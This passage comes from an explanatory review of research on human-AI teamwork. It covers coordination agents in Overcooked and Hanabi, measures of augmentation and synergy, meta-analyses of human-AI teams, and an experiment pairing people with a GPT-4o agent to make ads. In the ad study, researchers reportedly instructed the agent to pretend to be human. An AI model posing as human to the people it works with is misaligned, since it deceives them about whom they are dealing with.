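FCP agents scored four times as high in cross-play as self-play agents. FCP also closed the gap between playing with a copy and playing with a stranger, partly because its agents scored lower with their copies. Many papers report this gap as their main result, but it can be misleading because agents that play badly with everyone also have a small gap. In Forced Coordination, MEP had a gap of only five points because its agents scored 38 with their copies and 43 with strangers. Both scores amount to about two soups, in a kitchen where self-play agents make ten with their copies.

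### Two tests with people in 2026

State-Blocked Coordination, from May 2026, deliberately creates partners that behave unusually. The method marks certain situations at random, such as standing at a particular spot with an onion, and a partner loses points as it gets close to one. The partner still has to make soup, so it finds another way. The main agent plays some games with copies of itself and some with these partners, without being given the list of situations they avoid. As training goes on, the method less often marks situations that the task requires, because the main agent learns little from a partner that never picks up a dish.

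Kang and colleagues had 40 people play 35 one-minute games each, one for every combination of seven methods and five kitchens. The participants didn't know which method they were playing with, and the researchers counterbalanced the order. Their own method scored highest in every kitchen. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork.

The lead is large over self-play but small over E3T (2.9 soups a minute against 2.6). It is also hard to interpret, because Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each test kitchen but list only one setting for each rival method. Their method also uses two features of E3T, partners that sometimes move at random and a component that predicts the partner's next action. The test with people didn't include a version without these features, so it isn't clear how much the blocked situations contributed.

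The state-blocking agents trained in the same kitchens where people later met them. Cross Environment Co-Play, a method from Zhang, Liang and colleagues (November 2026), aims to produce an agent that can cope with an unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar kitchen. It combines the ideas behind FCP and CEC. A group of agents first trains by self-play in a stream of computer-generated kitchens, and copies are saved from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then learns to play with these copies, again in changing kitchens. At each step it must also predict how the kitchen will look a moment later, which it can't do well without guessing its partner's next move.

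The prediction task seems to matter. Varying partners and kitchens together had already produced poor results in the CEC research, and cross-play scores dropped clearly when Zhang, Liang and colleagues removed the prediction task.

The researchers recruited 73 people through Prolific and assigned each to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents, in random order. The new agent's average score across the two kitchens was significantly higher than that of each of the other five, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens and the new agent had not trained in either. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

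A situation in Coordination Ring, with another AI agent as partner, shows what this adaptability might consist of. The agent is holding an onion, and can add it to a pot that already has two onions or a nearer pot that has one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, apparently because it can rely on the partner to bring the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to use the fuller pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. The agent's internal estimate of its partner's skill also loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the human participants reported.

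Neither study tested the other's method, so it's unclear which method produces the better partner. Both studies support training agents with varied partners, but their games lasted only one minute in one study and 200 steps in the other. Neither shows whether people and agents would develop a better routine over an afternoon, or whether an agent that adapts quickly would still have an advantage by then.

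### How well stand-ins predict results with people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers do most of their development with cross-play or human proxies. The May study makes it possible to check cross-play against results with people. State-Blocked Coordination came first on both measures, but cross-play was a poor guide to choosing among the other methods. Averaged over all five kitchens, FCP scored 224 in cross-play, compared with 126 for E3T and 108 for MEP. With people, FCP pairs delivered 1.4 soups a minute, the fewest of the three, compared with 2.1 for MEP pairs and 2.6 for E3T pairs.

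One possible reason is that skilled play doesn't prepare an agent for some of the mistakes people make. E3T's practice partner makes random moves throughout training. FCP's partners come from self-play, and a person may play more strangely than any of them. The comparison covers only a handful of methods, so this is a guess.

Human proxies have a somewhat better record. In both 2026 studies, the method that ranked first with proxies also ranked first with people. But the proxies in both studies learned from the recordings that Carroll and colleagues released in 2019. Zhang, Liang and colleagues set aside five recorded games per kitchen for the proxy they used in testing, and only three for Forced Coordination. Much of the evidence about how agents would work with people therefore comes from proxies based on a few dozen games by Mechanical Turk workers, and the original researchers had already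 removed the worst games.

Most of the original imitators played about as well as an average person in three of the kitchens, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. They also don't learn, while people figure out a partner's habits within minutes. These proxies are good enough to weed out agents that fail with anyone unlike themselves, but much less reliable for estimating how many points an improvement would add to a real team's score.

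### Whether Overcooked tests coordination

The game itself creates a further problem for cross-play scores. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that most failures in the original Overcooked happen because agents encounter situations they have never seen, and have little to do with conflicting conventions. For example, when someone leaves a dish on an unusual counter, the agent may stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. The researchers saw this when they played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including those trained alongside a model that imitated people.

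A guessing game illustrates the distinction. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can turn on two lights, an odd-numbered one for one animal and an even-numbered one for the other. Bob sees the light and has to name the animal. He can always get it right by checking whether the number is odd or even, so he and Alice don't need to agree on a code beforehand. Yet agents trained by self-play fail with partners they didn't train with. If the Alice that Bob trains with always presses button 3, he never learns what the other buttons' lights mean.

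To test this idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by a slightly modified version. They had the agents in the second group play one another, saved every tenth situation that came up, and started further self-play from those situations. The agents still learned only with their own copies, but now had to handle the kinds of disorder that arise between unfamiliar partners.

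| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary self-play | Cross-play, varied starting points | Remaining gap to score with own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 44 |

The change more than doubled the score in two kitchens and almost eliminated the gap in Forced Coordination. Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages had hardly any gap to begin with. This is good evidence that unfamiliar situations cause much of the trouble. It also makes it more plausible that Carroll and colleagues' imitator helped mainly by being erratic, an explanation they thought unlikely.

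But the conclusion that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers is too strong for Coordination Ring. The cooks in that kitchen have to agree on a direction, and the gap is still 71 points. The shared pool of starting points might also have led the ten agents to develop similar habits, which would make them less like strangers.

How much agents' scores drop with an unfamiliar partner also depends on the details of training, so no single number describes the drop. In Forced Coordination, Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents averaged 138 in cross-play, while Kang and colleagues' averaged 10. Both groups used versions of the same learning algorithm, and their agents scored about 200 when paired with copies of themselves.

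The new game, OvercookedV2, makes it harder to score well without coordination. Recipes now vary, and a sign shows which one to cook. Each cook can see only the nearby squares, so one may know the recipe while the other doesn't. Researchers can also randomise where the cooks start. In some kitchens, a cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to the partner for a small points penalty. In others, the only feedback is whether a delivery succeeds, so the cooks have to work out a code as they play. Other kitchens have neither the button nor the feedback, and a cook has to infer the recipe from what the partner puts in the pot.

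Varied starting points are no longer enough. In the simpler kitchen with the button, self-play agents scored 154 with their copies but −55 with strangers, a negative score that was possible because wrong dishes lose points. Varied starting points raised the score with strangers only to −17. Gessler and colleagues watched the games and found that self-play agents had invented private codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, that strangers didn't understand. FCP scored 46 with strangers in that kitchen, the best of the four methods tested, but only 64 with its own copies.

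These results come from agents playing with other agents. They show that the new kitchens are hard for existing training methods, but they do not yet show that success in them predicts success with people. Both human tests in 2026 still used the original game.

### Hanabi and what people think of their partners

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, also relies on hidden information. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and in the two-player version each player holds five. Together they build one pile per colour, in ascending order. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Discarding a card restores a token. Three wrongly played cards end the game, and a perfect score is 25.

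Because hints are scarce, good players infer more from them than their literal meaning. If Ann tells Ben that one of his cards is red, he may also guess that he can play it now, because otherwise she wouldn't have used a hint token. Agents trained by self-play also attach extra meanings to hints, but these can be arbitrary. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for which a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was safe to play. According to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together.

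A method called Other-Play disrupts some of these codes by shuffling the colour names between the two players during training, so a code that depends on "red" stops working. In published tests, an Other-Play agent averaged 24.1 with a copy of itself, 22.5 with agents from other training runs and 15.8 with people. The test with people was small, but it again suggests that cross-play scores overstate how well an agent plays with people. Pairs of people on one Hanabi website averaged about 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). This baseline is also uncertain, because online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

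In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues studied whether people liked such an agent in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. They compared Other-Play with SmartBot, which follows rules written by a person. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each agent, in counterbalanced order and without knowing which was which. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and participants to prefer it, because its designers had built it for unfamiliar partners.

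Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and considered it the better player. They were split only on mental workload, and comments suggest that some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

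Some participants preferred the agent with which they did worse. One scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, and another scored 57 and 28, yet both preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced judged Other-Play much more harshly than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that a partner who plays unpredictably makes this knowledge useless.

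The study had 29 participants and used randomly shuffled decks, so it could have missed a real difference in scores and doesn't show that the two agents were equally good. The gap between scores and opinions is more convincing because it appears within individual participants. It is unclear how far that gap extends beyond keen Hanabi players and these two agents.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) returned to Hanabi with 241 participants to find out which measurable properties of an agent are associated with people preferring it as a partner (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*). They first measured the agents without any people, using task performance and quantities from information theory and game theory, then compared these measurements with the preferences of people who had played with the agents. Other measures, such as how varied an agent's actions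 were, predicted those preferences better than game score did.

This finding fits the 2021 result that a good score doesn't guarantee a popular partner, and it comes from about eight times as many people. But it is a correlation, so it doesn't show that training an agent to vary its actions would make people like it. Researchers therefore still have to ask people whether they would accept an agent. They now use Hanabi to develop ways of asking, and 94 Hanabi players helped test the rating scales in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026).

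## Testing whether a team outperforms its members

The Overcooked and Hanabi studies mostly compare one AI partner with another. They can show which partner is better, but not whether the person needed a partner or whether the AI would have done better without the person. To find that out, researchers need to score each member working alone as well as the team.

### Augmentation and synergy

Let $H$ be the human's score alone, $A$ the AI's score alone and $T$ the team's score, all on the same task. Then

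$$\text{augmentation} = T - H, \qquad \text{synergy} = T - \max(H, A),$$

where $\max(H, A)$ is the larger of the two solo scores. Synergy is positive only if the team beats both members, which some researchers call "complementarity".

Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether 100 X-rays show a fracture.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 58 | 12 |
| Doctor wrong | 22 | 8 |

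The doctor alone gets 58 + 12 = 70 right, and the AI alone gets 58 + 22 = 80. With the AI's advice, the doctor gets 78. Augmentation is therefore 78 − 70 = 8 and synergy is 78 − 80 = −2, which means the team does better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone.

The relevant figure depends on the alternative to the team. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the hospital can't use the AI alone, so augmentation is the figure that matters. If the hospital may let the AI decide, the team makes two fewer correct diagnoses in every hundred than the AI would alone, and it also takes up the doctor's time. Even then, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) notes that a person who catches rare but very harmful errors may be worth keeping. A plain count of right answers gives those errors no extra weight.

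The doctor and the AI disagree on 34 X-rays. If the doctor never abandons an answer that the AI shares, the team's score depends only on how it settles those 34. Always choosing the correct answer would give 92, made up of the 58 X-rays that both get right, the 22 that only the AI gets right and the 12 that only the doctor gets right. Tossing a coin each time would give about 75, and always following the AI would give 80. A score of 78 means that the team settled 20 of the 34 disagreements correctly, and it needed 23 to beat the AI.

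*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns this into a general condition. Each time the doctor overrules the AI, the team gains a case if the AI was wrong and loses one if it was right. $T - A$ is therefore the number of helpful overrides minus the number of harmful ones. In the example, there are two more harmful overrides than helpful ones, but many different patterns of reliance could produce that difference.

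Campagner and colleagues checked seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. In one set, radiologists reading knee scans got 76 per cent right by themselves, the AI got 80 per cent, and the radiologists got 77 per cent after seeing its advice. They overruled the AI 202 times when it was wrong and 238 times when it was right. Synergy appeared only in the three sets in which the clinicians started out slightly more accurate than the AI. The biggest gain, about 9 percentage points, is also the least certain, because it comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 X-ray images.

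How much a pair could gain depends on how much its members' mistakes overlap, as well as on their solo scores. If a doctor gets 70 of 100 cases right and an AI gets 80, the doctor might be right only on cases that the AI also gets right. Always picking the better of their two answers would then give 80, no more than the AI scores alone. If the doctor were instead right on all 20 of the AI's mistakes, it would give 100. A less accurate AI can therefore be the better partner if its mistakes differ from the doctor's.

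People also have to notice when the AI adds nothing new. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about an MIT study from November 2026, reports that even a very capable assistant won't improve a person's accuracy if the person doesn't realise that it is repeating what they already know. This can even make the team perform worse, presumably because the person mistakes the repetition for a second opinion.

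The ceiling of 92 applies only to a team that picks one of its two members' answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a team can also reach an answer that neither member proposed. If one member values a house at £280,000 and the other at £320,000, their average may be closer to the selling price than either estimate. Something similar happened in the largest clinical data set, which covered bowel lesions. The endoscopists and the AI were both wrong in 1,371 cases, but the endoscopists still reached the right answer in 245 of them. They also abandoned 173 correct answers that had matched the AI's.

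### Why the AI needs its own score

A study that tests people with and without an AI measures $T$ and $H$ but not $A$. In the X-ray example, such a study would find a gain of 8 points. That gain is consistent with an AI that scores 60 alone (a synergy of 8), 80 (a loss of 2) or 95 (a loss of 17). Recruiting more participants would make the estimate of the gain more precise but would not narrow down these possibilities.

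Most research still leaves out the AI's score, even though running the AI on the test cases usually costs much less than recruiting people. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 included a score for the AI alone. The AI must be tested on the same cases as the team and scored the same way. With a language model, the instructions also matter, because a careless prompt lowers $A$ and can make an ordinary team look synergistic.

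*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) gives an example of the full calculation. The team of a person and a language model scored 0.5338 on average, against 0.4842 for the better of the two benchmarks, so synergy was 0.0496, or about 10 per cent. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers used a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling their participants with repeats allowed and recalculating the difference, which gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0001. However, the "human alone" also received recommendations from a conventional optimisation algorithm, as did the model and the team. The result therefore shows what the person and the model add to each other when both already have the algorithm, which is a narrower finding than synergy between an unaided person and an AI.

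### When neither member can do the task alone

In the tile puzzle, the Helper can't move the tiles and the Worker can't see the target, so $H$ and $A$ would both be zero and a single solved puzzle would count as synergy. That result would follow from the puzzle's rules and wouldn't measure how well the two work together. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues excludes tasks of this kind.

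Researchers can compare whole teams instead. For the tile puzzle, they could test a person with an AI, two people, and two copies of the AI, and calculate

$$T_{HA} - \max(T_{HH}, T_{AA}),$$

where the subscripts show who is in the pair. A positive result means that the mixed pair has an advantage over both of the unmixed ones. The researchers would have to test the mixed pair both ways round, since a model might describe patterns well and move tiles badly. They could also let one person see the target and move the tiles. The distance between that person's score and the team's would show how much the pair loses by having to communicate.

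In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared whole teams on a different task: checking whether published social science findings can be reproduced. Teams of people with AI assistance beat teams led by an AI, but they did not beat teams of people working without AI. If the study had not included human-only teams, its results would have looked like a success for AI assistance.

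### Hedges' g

One experiment counts correct diagnoses and another measures errors in house prices. To average such results, researchers convert each difference to Hedges' $g$, which measures it against the spread of scores within the groups:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}, \qquad J \approx 1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2) - 9}.$$

$M_1$ is the team's average score. $M_2$ is the human's solo average when researchers are testing for augmentation, and the better of the human's and the AI's solo averages when they are testing for synergy. The standard deviation $s$ measures how far scores typically fall from their group's average. The factor $J$ uses the sample sizes, $n_1$ and $n_2$, to correct for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. With 20 people in each group, it shrinks the result by about 2 per cent.

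If the scores in the X-ray example have a standard deviation of 10 points, the augmentation of 8 becomes a $g$ of about 0.8 and the synergy of −2 becomes about −0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These labels can mislead because $g$ also depends on how much the scores vary. Among doctors whose scores have a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same loss of two diagnoses would give a $g$ of about −0.5, although patients would be no worse off than in the first case.

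### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to be in English and report an original experiment in which people and an AI worked together on a task. It also had to give scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate $g$. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several versions of the AI or measured performance in several ways. The statistical model allowed for results from the same experiment being related.

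On average, the teams beat the humans alone (augmentation of 0.64) but did worse than their better member (synergy of −0.23).

| Group | Effect sizes | Synergy ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

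The average is a poor predictor of any particular team's result. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98 per cent of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the average was negative, but 140 of 315 effect sizes were positive.

In decision tasks, people choose from a set of options or give a number, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text. Results differed significantly between the two kinds of task, but the gain in creation tasks could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks leave more routine work for the AI to take over. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person then picked one.

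Dividing up the work might therefore help with decisions too, but only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In one, an AI sorted images when its estimated reliability was higher than a person's, and passed the rest to people. The team got 84 per cent right, against 67 for people alone and 75 for the AI alone. In another, physical therapists gave feedback on the features an AI used to assess patients. Together they were 93 per cent accurate, against 75 for the therapists alone and 87 for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's drafts (4.7) but worse than those people wrote from scratch (5.8).

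The team's performance depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. One of the included studies used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People identifying birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent with the AI, more than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

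The design of the experiments explains part of this pattern. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision. A person who ignored the AI completely would have zero synergy when the human was the better member and negative synergy when the AI was. Such people would therefore account for some of the gap between the two groups, but not for the positive synergy of 0.46, so the humans who were better than the AI must have benefited from it.

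### How old the AI systems are

The papers in the 2024 meta-analysis appeared before most experiments with chatbots. Of the 370 effect sizes, 198 involve deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, and 107 involve simpler statistical models. The other 65 come from Wizard of Oz studies, which had no working AI. Synergy was −0.59 with the simpler models and −0.02 with deep learning, so the older, simpler models account for much of the negative average. The estimates rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have expected generative AI to bring synergy.

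So far, teams of people and generative AI have, on average, performed worse than the better of the two working alone. *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. As of 26 October 2026, it estimates augmentation, the team's gain over people alone, at 0.53. It estimates synergy, the team's gain over the better of the two, at −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Without eight outlying experiments, the synergy estimate is −0.20, which is still significantly below zero. Vaccaro and colleagues again found better results where people and AI divided the work.

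This doesn't show that teams have become worse at working together, because a stronger AI raises $\max(H, A)$ and the person then has to contribute more for the team to match it. The synergy estimate also rests on only 54 experiments, and researchers who test the AI alone may choose different tasks from those who don't. The experiments come from peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, so most of the experiments probably used models much weaker than the best of late 2026.

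AI agents found the papers for *AutoAnalysis*, decided which to include and extracted the numbers, and the analysis updates itself as new papers come out. In samples of 30 papers, a model from a different company agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the inclusion decisions based on the full paper. It found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were just as small, so errors may remain, but it would take many to turn a loss of this size into a gain.

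### Would people do better if they could learn?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people so little chance to learn. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave participants outcome feedback, that is, told them the right answer after they had decided. Without that feedback, someone can work with an AI for an hour and never find out when the AI tends to be wrong.

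Berger and colleagues re-analysed all 370 effect sizes according to whether participants had feedback and whether the AI explained its advice.

| Condition | Estimated synergy ($g$) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

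A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95 per cent probability, given the data and the model's assumptions. Both intervals for feedback include zero, so teams with feedback may have no synergy. The intervals are wide because the ten papers cover tasks as different as screening baggage, predicting basketball games and sorting recyclables. The papers contributed 98 effect sizes, but results from the same paper often share participants and materials, so they provide less information than 98 separate studies would. Only 24 of the effect sizes involve both feedback and explanations.

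The evidence for a difference between conditions is stronger than the evidence that any condition produces synergy. Among studies with explanations, the data favour models with a feedback effect over models without one by a factor of 21. Across all studies, the factor is only 2.4, which is weak evidence. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can check it against the outcome, and that otherwise it may just make bad advice more persuasive.

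None of the 74 papers randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not, so the comparison is correlational. Papers with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways that raise synergy. For example, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), one of the ten, Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, to give synergy a better chance. All their teams beat both members, and explanations did not significantly improve on showing how confident the AI was. The even match could explain those gains as well as the feedback could. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. But this can't rule out the influence of combinations of characteristics, or of characteristics that nobody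 recorded.

The data from Bansal and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that feedback and explanations taught participants to recognise the AI's mistakes. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, re-analysed more than 65,000 answers from that study. The teams achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the gain that perfect choice would have allowed, and they did worse than people working alone on every question that the AI got wrong. If participants had learned to recognise the AI's mistakes, the teams should have done better than people working alone on at least some of those questions. However, averages over a whole session could hide improvement near the end. Riedl and Weidmann found a different pattern when people could chat with a language model instead of receiving fixed advice.

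Berger and colleagues found three data sets that recorded answers case by case. In these data sets, people learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. A simple experiment could test the question. Researchers would give all participants the same AI and the same cases, show the right answers to a random half of the participants, and compare the two groups on later cases, once people have had time to learn.

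### Whether participants could have decided well

Studies of human-AI teams often attribute a disappointing score to the person trusting the AI too much or too little. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), which appeared in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that many experiments can't support this conclusion. An experimenter can call a decision bad only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out a better one from the same information the participant had. Participants therefore need to know what their options are, how the experimenter will score them, and how the information on the screen relates to the outcome.

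One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be late. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a late flight or turn down one that is on time. They know that the AI is 80 per cent accurate, but not how often flights are late.

The right decision can depend on that missing number, the share of flights that are late. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80 per cent of late flights and 80 per cent of punctual ones. It warns that a flight will be late. If half of all flights are late, the warning is right 80 per cent of the time, and the participant should not book. If only 10 flights in 100 are late, the AI flags 8 of those but also 18 of the 90 punctual ones. The warning is then right in 8 cases out of 26, or 31 per cent, and the participant should book. Someone who guesses the wrong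 rate will look biased for or against the AI, even if they reasoned correctly from that guess.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 39 used tasks with scorable right answers, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. In 25 studies, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay, so a participant trying to maximize their pay could look like a poor decision-maker.

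The critique doesn't invalidate the synergy scores. If the team gets 78 cases right and the AI gets 80, the team did worse, whatever anyone told the participants. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show whether AI advice changes accuracy, even when it can't show that people decided badly. The standard for judging the person does need to change. In the X-ray example, choosing perfectly would get 92 cases right, but only someone who already knew the answers could do that.

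Suppose the AI marks each answer as confident or unsure. Of the 34 disagreements, it marks 15 as unsure, and the doctor is right on 9 of those. It marks the other 19 as confident, and the doctor is right on 3. The best rule is to trust the doctor when the AI is unsure and the AI when it is confident, which gives 58 + 9 + 16 = 83 correct answers. A doctor who knows how reliable the labels are can work out this rule, and one who gets outcome feedback might learn it, but a doctor who has neither can't fairly be blamed for scoring 78.

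Working doctors rarely have such neat information either, so an experiment that supplies it may seem less realistic. Hullman and colleagues reply that people outside the laboratory have their own goals and experience, and that experimenters can't assume participants bring the same ones to an invented task. This reply is convincing for crowdworkers judging imaginary flights. It is less convincing for a trial where radiologists use a new AI on their usual kind of scan, because their incomplete knowledge of the AI is part of what the hospital needs to test.

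## Experiments with language models as teammates

In most of the experiments used to estimate synergy, a person saw an AI's answer and accepted or rejected it. A language model can also chat, draft and edit, so researchers can substitute it for a human colleague and compare the results.

### Making advertisements with a person or with GPT-4o

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, run in October 2024. Americans recruited through Prolific used an early version of the Pairit software to make display ads for a think tank's annual report. The researchers randomly paired each person with either another participant or an agent running on GPT-4o, and participants did not learn which until the closing survey.

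The partners shared a workspace with a chat window on one side and the current ad on the other. Either partner, human or AI, could send messages, rewrite the headline and text, choose one of seven stock images, or generate a new one with DALL-E 3. The AI agent couldn't submit a finished ad. Every ten seconds, the software sent GPT-4o the ad, a screenshot of the image, the chat and a list of the agent's past actions, and GPT-4o chose the next action or waited. Participants had 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could, and two of them won $100 prizes based on both quantity and quality. The human pairs also had DALL-E 3, so the experiment compares human and AI partners, rather than work with and without AI.

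The March 2025 version of the paper reports 2,310 participants. The October 2026 version reports 2,234, of whom 1,258 worked with the agent and 976 with another person. The difference arises because Ju and Aral now exclude 83 sessions, 14 per cent of the human pairs, in which one partner quit or ran out of time. An agent never quits, so the exclusion affects only the human pairs, leaving those in which both partners finished. The headline result has also fallen, from 60 per cent more ads per person in the first abstract to 50 per cent.

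| Measure | Result with the agent, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|
| Messages each participant sent | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 24% higher |
| Participant's own edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of the text that the partner wrote | 58%, against 50% |
| Ads per team | 5.8, against 7.6 |
| Ads per person | 5.8, against 3.9 |
| Rated text quality, on a 7-point scale | 0.32 points higher |
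| Rated image quality, on a 7-point scale | 0.14 points lower |
| Clicks, cost per click and reading time | No detectable difference |

People paired with an agent typed less and gave more instructions than people paired with another human. They also handed over more work once they liked the agent's writing. Its share of the text was 6.6 percentage points higher in the three minutes after someone first praised its writing than in the three minutes before. Human pairs spent more of their messages on small talk and feelings, and those that did so most also tended to produce the most ads. Among pairs with an agent, those that spent more of their messages this way tended to produce fewer ads.

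The extra messages partly reflect how Ju and Aral set up the agent. They instructed it to consult the person before every action, ask questions, and prod anyone who went quiet. An agent told to get on with the task might have led to far fewer messages.

The instructions also told the model to pretend to be human, but in the closing survey 94.5 per cent of its partners said they had taken it for an AI or were neutral. About 43 per cent of the people who had worked with a human said the same of their partner. Because many people in the human pairs had doubts about whom they were talking to, those pairs are not a clean sample of how people treat each other.

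### How good the ads were

A separate group of 1,168 people each rated about 40 mock-ups of the ads. They preferred the text from teams with an agent and the images from human pairs. The main analysis accounts for several people rating the same ad but not for one team making several ads, so it overstates the certainty of these differences. Ju and Aral did account for teams making several ads when they analysed the ads they later published. Among those ads, the text advantage of teams with an agent is still clear, and their image disadvantage is only just significant.

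Ads made with an agent also resembled one another more. Ju and Aral measured this with a program that places texts with similar meanings close together, calculating how far each ad lay from its group's average. People who left more of the writing to the agent produced more typical ads.

In January and February 2025, Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of team did about equally well. Given the published standard error, the agent could have lowered the click rate by as much as 6 per cent or raised it by as much as 4 per cent.

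Ju and Aral nevertheless argue that the agent raised clicks by about 1 per cent through better text. They get this figure by multiplying the agent's effect on text ratings by the association between text ratings and clicks. But they didn't randomise text quality, so ads with good text may have had other attractions. A plausible reason why the agent's ads didn't get more clicks overall is that a weakness elsewhere offset the better text.

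### What "50 per cent more productive" means

Human pairs made 7.6 ads on average, or 3.8 to 3.9 per person, while one person working with an agent made 5.8. The agent therefore raised output per person by about half.

Some of that gap may come from the rules of the task. In a human pair, both partners had to confirm each submission, while a person working with an agent could submit alone.

A more serious problem is that nobody worked alone. If a person working alone makes six ads in 40 minutes, the agent added nothing to output, and the apparent gain only reflects the time two people lose in reaching agreement. If that person makes three, the agent nearly doubled output. Ju and Aral acknowledge this gap and point to other studies in which AI tools made individuals more productive, but those studies involved other tasks. A manager can use Ju and Aral's data to choose between pairing employees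 with each other and giving each of them an agent, but not to tell whether either arrangement is better than having people work alone.

### Randomising the agent's personality

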